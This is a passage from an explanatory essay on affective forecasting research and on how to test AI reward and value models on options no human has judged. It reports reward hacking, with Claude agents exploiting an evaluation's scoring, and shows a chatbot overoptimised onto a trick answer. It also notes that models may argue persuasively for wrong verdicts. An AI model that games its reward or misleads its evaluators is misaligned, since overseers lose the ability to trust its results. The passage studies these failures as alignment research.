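On average, people overestimated their positive feelings by about 3 points compared with these momentary records, and by about 2 points compared with how they remembered the day that evening. They overestimated their negative feelings by about 6 points compared with the momentary records, but their forecasts did not differ reliably from what they remembered. Whether the forecasts of negative feelings were accurate therefore depends on whether momentary records or evening memories are the better measure of how bad a day was.

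In their forecasts for the whole week, people overestimated negative feelings by 16 points compared with the momentary records and by 8 points compared with their memory of the week. They overestimated positive feelings by only about 3 points compared with the momentary records, and did not reliably overestimate them compared with memory.

Each morning for two weeks, 69 people in a second study named the event they were least looking forward to and predicted how it would make them feel. On a five-point scale, they overestimated their negative feelings by 0.16 and underestimated their positive feelings by 0.15.

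These average errors are small, but they can be small even if the individual forecasts are useless. Someone who predicted 50 every day would be right on average if their feelings varied around 50. Moeck and colleagues therefore distinguish *absolute accuracy*, how close the predicted level is to the actual one, from *relative accuracy*, whether higher predictions go with higher actual levels.

People had some ability to predict how much better or worse than usual they would feel. When someone predicted that the next day would be 10 points more positive than their usual day, it turned out to be about 3 points more positive. Forecasts tracked actual feelings more closely in the second study, where each extra point of predicted negative feeling went with about half a point more actual negative feeling, and each extra point of predicted positive feeling went with about 0.6 of a point more actual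 positive feeling.

### Experiences that change the person

People predicting how they will feel tomorrow can draw on many similar days. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some choices leave people with no such experience to draw on. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates her argument with durian, a fruit with a notorious smell. Nobody can tell you what it tastes like or how much you will like it until you have tasted it. Paul calls an experience *epistemically transformative* if it teaches you something you couldn't have learned without having it.

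An experience is *personally transformative* if it changes your core preferences. Paul's main example, having a child, can do this and also teach you what you couldn't have known beforehand about how it feels. In her view, people want to make such decisions by imagining what each possible future would be like for them, judging how good it would be and choosing the best. But prospective parents can't imagine what having their child would be like, and even if they could, they would judge it by preferences that parenthood may change. Paul concludes that they can't rationally compare the two futures in this way. She suggests that they instead decide whether they want to discover what parenthood is like and who they would become.

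Some philosophers reply that people can learn enough about an experience from others who have had it. Richard Pettigrew treats the decision as affecting several people, the present self and the possible future selves, and counts all their preferences. This addresses the change in preferences, but the person deciding still needs some idea of what the future selves would prefer.

Mathony and Messerli (2022), in *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting*, tried to test Paul's argument with existing data. They reasoned that if transformation makes futures especially hard to imagine, people should forecast their happiness less accurately for transformative events, such as a serious illness, than for others, such as a football match. They took the 84 studies Levine and colleagues had collected, discarded those that didn't measure general happiness or didn't fit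 either category, and compared the rest.

| Kind of event | Studies | Participants | Average error, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative | 4 | 926 | 0.71 |
| Not transformative | 44 | 4,104 | 0.70 |

The difference was small enough for Mathony and Messerli to call the errors statistically equivalent. In a poster about the work, they suggest that the same biases affect both kinds of forecast, and that having lived through something helps less than one might expect because people misremember how it felt.

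The result is weaker than one would expect from the number of participants. The statistical test treats each participant as a separate piece of evidence, which makes the averages for these studies look precise. But four studies cover very few of the ways an experience can transform someone, and a fifth with a very different result could change the average considerably.

Averages within each study can also hide the failure that Paul describes. Suppose everyone predicts a happiness of 7 after having a child, and half end up at 9 and half at 5. The average error is zero, although nobody's forecast was right and no one could have used it to decide. Even if people forecast unfamiliar events as accurately as familiar ones, an error of 0.7 standard deviations is large, so the comparison may show that they forecast both badly.

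### Whether happiness can stand in for value

The test also assumes that happier outcomes are more valuable. Mathony and Messerli defend this by citing passages where Paul links happiness to value, such as her discussion of evidence that parents are less happy than people without children. They acknowledge that she rejects hedonism and thinks an experience can be worth having for what it reveals, even if it makes someone less happy. But they argue that this is her solution to the problem, while their study concerns the problem itself, which is whether people can imagine what an experience would be like.

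That is a reasonable defence of the study as a test of imagination, but it is less convincing if the aim is to learn what people value. Levine and colleagues give the example of parents whose child died years ago. The parents' general mood may be about the same as before the death, because they feel extreme distress only on the rare occasions when they think about it. Nobody would infer that the child's life hardly mattered to them, or that they should take less care of their other children. Similarly, people who kept electronic diaries of their feelings reported the same general mood a few months before and after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but felt intensely anxious, sad and angry about the attacks.

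People seem to forecast their feelings about an event better than their general happiness, and those feelings may also be a better guide to the event's value. But they may not reflect losses that a person never notices, such as a patient's erased memory of a dead friend. Most of Rowland's participants also preferred reality to an equally pleasant life in an experience machine.

Philosophers also disagree about whether people need to forecast their feelings to know what they value. *What is the role of affective forecasting in knowing what we value?* (Craciun, 2024) discusses Katherine, who lingers over her son's old baby clothes, envies a pregnant acquaintance and concludes that she values having another child. When the baby arrives, she feels disappointment and regret. Uku Tooming and Kengo Miyazono think that this reaction undermines her earlier conclusion and that she needed to predict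 her feelings to know what she valued. Craciun accepts that valuing something involves being disposed to feel certain emotions about it, such as joy when it goes well and fear when it is in danger. But she denies that people need to forecast these emotions to know what they value. She thinks they need a correct theory of what valuing involves.

If Craciun is right, a bad affective forecast doesn't always make a value judgment wrong. Someone might be poor at predicting how happy freedom would make them and still know that they value being free. This argument is stronger for familiar values in new circumstances than for a new kind of experience, whose value may depend mainly on what it is like.

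### When the wrong size gives the wrong order

For feedback, an error in the predicted level of a feeling is often harmless. A person choosing between two options needs to know only which is better. Suppose each option x has a true value u(x), and the person's forecast is u(x) + e(x), where e(x) is the error. If A is really better than B, the person will wrongly choose B when

e(B) − e(A) > u(A) − u(B)

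If the error is the same for both options, the left side is zero and the choice is correct, however large the error is.

Errors become a problem when they differ between options, and adaptation makes this likely. Jølstad points out that people adapt to some illnesses much more than to others. Patients with depression rate their condition as worse than the public does, the reverse of the usual pattern, and chronic pain has a lasting effect on wellbeing. One suggested reason is that pain and depression keep drawing people's attention, so they can't adapt by thinking about other things. The Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) names mental illness and chronic pain as the problems that donors and policymakers are most likely to undervalue.

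As a made-up example, suppose life with paraplegia is really worth 7 out of 10 and life with severe depression 3, but healthy people predict 3 for paraplegia and 4 for depression. They would choose depression over paraplegia, and asking more healthy people would not correct this shared mistake.

Prediction errors can also distort comparisons between something familiar and something new. Someone whose present life is worth 5 to them might find life abroad worth 6, but predict only 4 because they think mostly about the friends they would leave. They know what their present life is like, so they misjudge only the move.

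Few of the studies measure whether people correctly predict which options would make them feel better. An earlier analysis of 16 studies found an average correlation of 0.28 between predicted and experienced feelings. If both follow a bell curve, then of two people picked at random, the one who predicted more happiness would actually be happier about 59% of the time. But this compares different people, while feedback requires one person to rank several options. The correlation of 0.89 that Levine and colleagues found for feelings about the 2008 election has the same limitation, and much of it probably reflects the obvious difference between Obama's supporters and McCain's.

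The exam results come closer, because students correctly expected to be happiest about a better grade and least happy about a worse one. They also expected their general happiness to follow the same order, but by then it barely differed between grades.

The daily forecasts that Moeck and colleagues collected are the most useful here because they can be compared with the same person's experience. On the same bell-curve assumption, the first study implies that people could tell which of two days would feel better about 60% of the time, and the second that they could tell which of two unpleasant events would feel worse about two thirds of the time. Guessing would give 50%. People would probably do better with options that differ more, since ordinary days are often nearly alike. But the participants also had years of experience with such days. Mathony and Messerli's comparison doesn't show how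 much worse people would do without that experience, because it measured only the average size of the error.

When a developer weights separate ratings of possible futures by their probabilities, exaggerating how bad one future would feel can change the decision even if everyone ranked the futures correctly. The same happened with the two treatments in the table, where the value of the condition had to be multiplied by years of life.

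Researchers asked people with depression about it and found that the public underestimates how bad it is. A developer could likewise give more weight to raters who have lived through something similar to the new option, though someone would first have to judge which experiences are similar enough.

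## Testing value models on options no human has judged

People with depression can correct the public's forecasts about it, but nobody has owned a semi-sentient teddy bear, so there are no experienced raters to ask about one. This also makes it hard to test a value model on such an option, because nobody has the right answers to compare with the model's.

When no human has judged an option, researchers have to test a value model indirectly. They can withhold some existing human judgments from the model and check whether it predicts them, compare it with other models, look for options it scores too highly, or examine the reasons in its output.

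### Learning from a weaker teacher

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained a strong language model on a weaker model's answers instead of the correct ones. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong one for a future AI whose work people can't reliably judge.

They trained the weak model on correct labels and used it to label new questions, mistakes included. The strong model learned only from those labels. Another copy of the strong model learned from the correct labels, to show how well it could have done. The score is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

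PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher gets 60% of questions right, the student gets 70%, and a copy of the student trained on correct labels gets 80%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that gave exactly the same answers as its teacher would have a PGR of 0.

On 22 language tasks, including some about ethics, strong students often recovered about half the gap. On the task closest to value learning, predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, they usually recovered about 10% and almost never more than 20%. When the teacher was much weaker than the student, accuracy on this task often rose at first and then fell before the student had seen all the data once. Students also copied some of their teachers' mistakes, the same problem as in the example of the thirty mistaken comparisons.

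One remedy rewarded the student for being confident in its predictions, even when they contradicted the teacher's labels. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the typical recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It works if the student's initial tendencies are better than the teacher's labels. In the example of pleasure and consent, a learner that already tended towards the weights (1,1) would only become more confident in them.

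Later work has raised the scores. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two people spent a week on four promising methods and recovered 23% of the gap between two small Qwen models. A team of Claude agents then recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000. But the agents exploited the scoring in ways Anthropic had not anticipated, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains vanished in production. The agents could improve so quickly because an evaluation server held the hidden answers and scored each attempt, which no server could do for the teddy bears.

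Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their results may be too optimistic about AI that surpasses people. Their strong models had no special skill at imitating weak models, whereas an AI trained on human writing will be very good at imitating human mistakes. The strong models' pretraining text also probably contained the hidden answers in some form, because people who could do the tasks wrote it.

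Other results fit the second explanation. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) examined hundreds of saved versions of language models and concluded that students surpass weak teachers only after enough pretraining. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, used no human labels. Their method searches for a set of moral judgments that fit together well according to the model. Fine-tuning on these judgments worked at least as well as fine-tuning on human labels. However, the benchmarks used for scoring record what people already think. A model can recover those views from its pretraining text, which contains no views on an option that nobody has considered.

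### Other people's comparisons

A milder test is to train a reward model on one set of comparisons and test it on another. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) did this with weak teacher models and strong student models, using three datasets about helpful answers and three about harmless ones.

On held-back comparisons from the dataset they had learned from, students trained in the simplest way were on average 1.01 percentage points less accurate than the ceiling. On the other datasets about the same quality, the shortfall was 6.37 points. A developer who ran only the first test would have missed most of this shortfall. Training the students on the original labels instead of the weak teachers' labels would have removed only 1.15 of the 6.37 points.

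Le and colleagues kept each student's activations close to those of the pretrained model, which reduced the teachers' share of the shortfall to 0.23 points, but the total shortfall was still 5.45 points. One Qwen student trained this way did better than its teacher on the dataset they shared but 2.61 points worse on another dataset about helpfulness.

According to *Trust Functions* (2026), a teacher's confident mistakes are especially harmful when conditions change. The paper proposes teaching the student when to trust its teacher. Healthy people who are sure that life with paraplegia must be miserable would make this kind of mistake as teachers.

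The datasets also differed in their prompts, answer style and labelling, and Le and colleagues could not separate these effects. Some of the shortfall may therefore reflect raters who wanted different things, which no reward model could have predicted from the first group's choices. Predicting choices is difficult even within one dataset. *Preference learning in shades of gray* tested ten language models on a set of comparisons released by Anthropic, and all scored below 0.74 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Adding four simple measurements, including answer length and whether the answer was a refusal, raised the best score to 0.84.

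### Predicting later opinion

Many things that people now judge easily were once new, so history can provide a harder test. A developer could train a model on text written before the first heart transplant, describe the operation to it, and compare its judgment with what people later came to think.

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a version of this test from texts written between 1221 and 2022. For each century from the 13th to the 21st, they trained two language models to represent the people of the time. They summarised each model's values as 19 numbers, based on its answers to 5,104 questions. An AI then received each century's preferences in turn and scored points for being close to the values of later centuries.

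The simplest approach was to adopt each century's preferences as they arrived, and the alternative was to extend the trend. If approval of a practice fell from 80% to 60% over a century, for example, extending the trend in a straight line gives 40% for the next. Under one training method, a version that extended the trend scored highest, with 29.5 points, compared with 23.3 for the best version that only adopted current preferences. Under the other, adopting current preferences scored 31.7, the highest of all, and the trend-based versions scored between 29.8 and 31.3. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory.

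Another weakness of the test is that the 13th-century model may have kept some 21st-century values, because all 18 models began as Llama 3, which had already trained on modern text. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their models reflected historical trends only to a limited extent.

Newer models avoid the leak by training only on old text. *Introducing talkie* describes one with 13 billion parameters, trained on text from before 1931. Its developers measured how improbable the model rated nearly 5,000 descriptions of historical events, including some from after the cutoff, but they did not test values. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) suggests presenting such models with "future" events to see how they respond, and researchers could do the same with moral questions.

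Even then, it would be unclear whose values the model was extending. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) warns that conversations with such a model don't establish what people of its period believed. *Chronologic* (2026) adds that the written record is a biased sample of past behaviour, since servants, for example, left fewer books than their employers.

Surveys give better evidence of what people thought, though over shorter periods. In *Beyond Static Snapshots*, Pi, Miao and colleagues (2026) used the World Values Survey to predict the majority answers of 51 social groups in China and the United States in 2017 and 2018. Their best methods improved on an untrained baseline by up to 31% on questions used in training and 34% on new ones. The new questions were absent from the training data, but they had appeared in the previous survey, and the prompt format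 included the group's earlier answer. These methods therefore predict how existing opinions will change, which is easier than predicting opinions people haven't formed yet.

Later opinion isn't necessarily better either. *ProgressGym* measures progress by closeness to later centuries. This seems right for a model that starts in 1800 and foresees the abolition of slavery, but a model trained on German text up to 1925 and tested on German publications from 1938 would score well by predicting more hatred of Jews. A developer who counts only the first prediction as a success is judging by their own moral views, which also belong to a particular period.

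People's impressions of moral change are unreliable too. Yakura and colleagues cite evidence that people wrongly see the past as more moral than the present. In their experiment with 240 people, this illusion shrank more among those who talked to the model from *Introducing talkie* than among those who talked to a current model.

### What hiding an answer can't test

All these tests use options that somebody has judged. If some people have used a machine that understands them and keeps their secrets, a developer can withhold their judgments from training and test whether the model values that combination correctly. But these tests can't cover a feature that nobody has encountered. Two models that gave such a feature opposite values but otherwise agreed would get the same score on every such test.

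Historical tests partly avoid this. Heart transplants had a feature that was missing from all earlier text, and we now know what people think of them. If one method produced acceptable verdicts on transplants, test-tube babies and a dozen other novelties, using only text written before each one, we would have a reason to trust it on the next novelty. That reason would be much weaker if the next novelty were a new kind of mind rather than another medical procedure.

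### When every copy agrees

When reward models trained on the same comparisons disagree about an option, a developer can take this as a sign that the data don't determine how to judge it. The developer doesn't need to know the correct judgment to use this check. ReQueST used such disagreement to choose some of its questions.

The warning can fail when the models share a bias. Suppose a developer trains ten copies of a model on the raters' choices about pleasure and consent. The starting weights determine which option each copy prefers in the new pair. A copy will prefer (10,0), intense pleasure without consent, to (4,4) unless its consent weight starts more than 0.4 above its pleasure weight.

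Now suppose each starting weight is a random draw from a bell curve centred on zero. If the standard deviation is 0.1, there is a 98% chance that all ten copies will prefer pleasure without consent. If it is 1, there is a 99% chance that they will disagree. The data and the question are the same in both cases, so whether the developer gets a warning depends on the standard deviation, which they probably chose to make training run smoothly.

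Building the copies on different language models should help, since reward models built on Llama and Gemma ranked values differently. But it won't remove a bias they all share. In the test with legal assistants, nine models from three companies all tended to follow the surface feature, so a panel of them would often have agreed on it. *Preference learning in shades of gray* reports that ensembles make reward models more robust but leave blind spots that training can exploit.

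A developer could instead search for a model that fits all the data but reverses the verdict. In this example, the search would quickly find (0,2). But a large network can fit almost any data and still give any verdict on a new option, so an unrestricted search would find a reversal every time. For the search to be a useful test, the developer has to decide which rival models are reasonable, and the data don't determine that choice.

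### Looking at what a reward model likes best

A reward model can predict people's choices well and still lead another system to make very bad ones. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) shows this with a chatbot that can give three answers to a prompt. The reward gives 60% of its weight to true acceptability and 40% to an irrelevant feature that raters happened to like.

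| Answer | Original share | True acceptability | Irrelevant feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Trick | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

If we draw two different answers from the original chatbot, the reward model ranks them correctly 92% of the time. It goes wrong only when one of them is the trick, which the chatbot rarely produces, so the reward model would look excellent in a test on held-back comparisons.

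Reinforcement learning then makes high-reward answers more common. In the standard version, the new share of each answer is proportional to

original share × e^(reward / λ)

where λ sets how strongly training holds the chatbot to its original behaviour. A smaller λ means harder optimisation. Gans gives the acceptability at the start and in the limit, and the formula supplies the steps between them.

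| λ | Good | Mediocre | Trick | Average reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.03 | 92% | 1% | 7% | 0.620 | 0.861 |
| 0.01 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Approaching 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

The training at first replaces mediocre answers with good ones, but then starts replacing those with answers that use the trick, and the chatbot ends up worse than it started. The average reward rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the reward would think the chatbot was steadily improving. This is called *overoptimisation*.

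Gans recommends a larger λ when the reward may be wrong. He also suggests leaving the chatbot as it is and choosing among its answers afterwards, which keeps more options available if people's priorities change. But this doesn't help if the same flawed reward is used to choose. If 100 answers are sampled, there is an 87% chance that at least one is the trick, and it would be chosen because it gets the highest reward. The average acceptability would be about 0.47.

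Overoptimisation can also serve as a test. A developer can optimise hard against a reward model in a safe setting and then inspect the option it scores highest. In this case, seeing the trick answer once would reveal a fault that thousands of ordinary comparisons could miss. ReQueST worked in much the same way when it found the far corner of its map that the reward model had overrated.

Inspecting the highest-scoring option works only if someone can recognise when it is bad. Choosing the highest score also tends to select options that the model has overrated. Suppose 1,000 unfamiliar options are all equally good, and the model's errors about them follow a bell curve. The option with the highest score will be overrated by about 3.2 standard deviations on average. If the options are beyond anyone's experience, people may be unable to tell whether the top-scoring one is unusually good or the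 model has greatly overrated it.

### Judging the reasons

People who can't assess a verdict may still be able to assess the reasons for it. Suppose a model approves of the teddy bears on the grounds that their brain tissue can't feel pain. Neuroscientists could investigate that claim without first deciding whether the bears are a good idea. Burns and colleagues describe related proposals in which models criticise each other's work or break a problem into parts that people can check.

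A model's reason for judging a new option also applies to familiar cases. If a model excuses the doctor who erased a memory on the grounds that the patient feels better, the same reason would excuse secretly sedating a grieving widow. Most people would reject that, so the model would have to drop the reason or point to a relevant difference. The judgments people already have can therefore help test the model's reason, even though none of them is about the new option.

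The process can end at a premise that people can't check. For example, one model may give more weight to comfort than to wishes, while another does the opposite. People could usefully learn from the models' reasons what the disagreement was about, but not which model was right. The reasons a model writes also may not describe what produced its verdict.

A more general objection is that people may accept a reason because it is well put. Customers were pleased with the shopping chatbot that learned from immediate ratings until they found out what they had bought. Suppose people accept 80% of a model's arguments for right verdicts and 70% of its arguments for wrong ones. If half of the verdicts it argues for are right, only about 53% of the ones people accept will be right. Training the model to produce convincing arguments could narrow the gap between the two acceptance rates further, since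 it would also learn to argue more convincingly for wrong verdicts.

A developer could measure how convincing a model is on each side of a question by having it argue for both verdicts. If people accept whichever argument they hear, their acceptance isn't evidence that the verdict is right. But measuring how often they accept arguments for the wrong side requires questions with known answers, and people may be easier to mislead about an unfamiliar option, such as teddy bears with human brain tissue, than about those questions.
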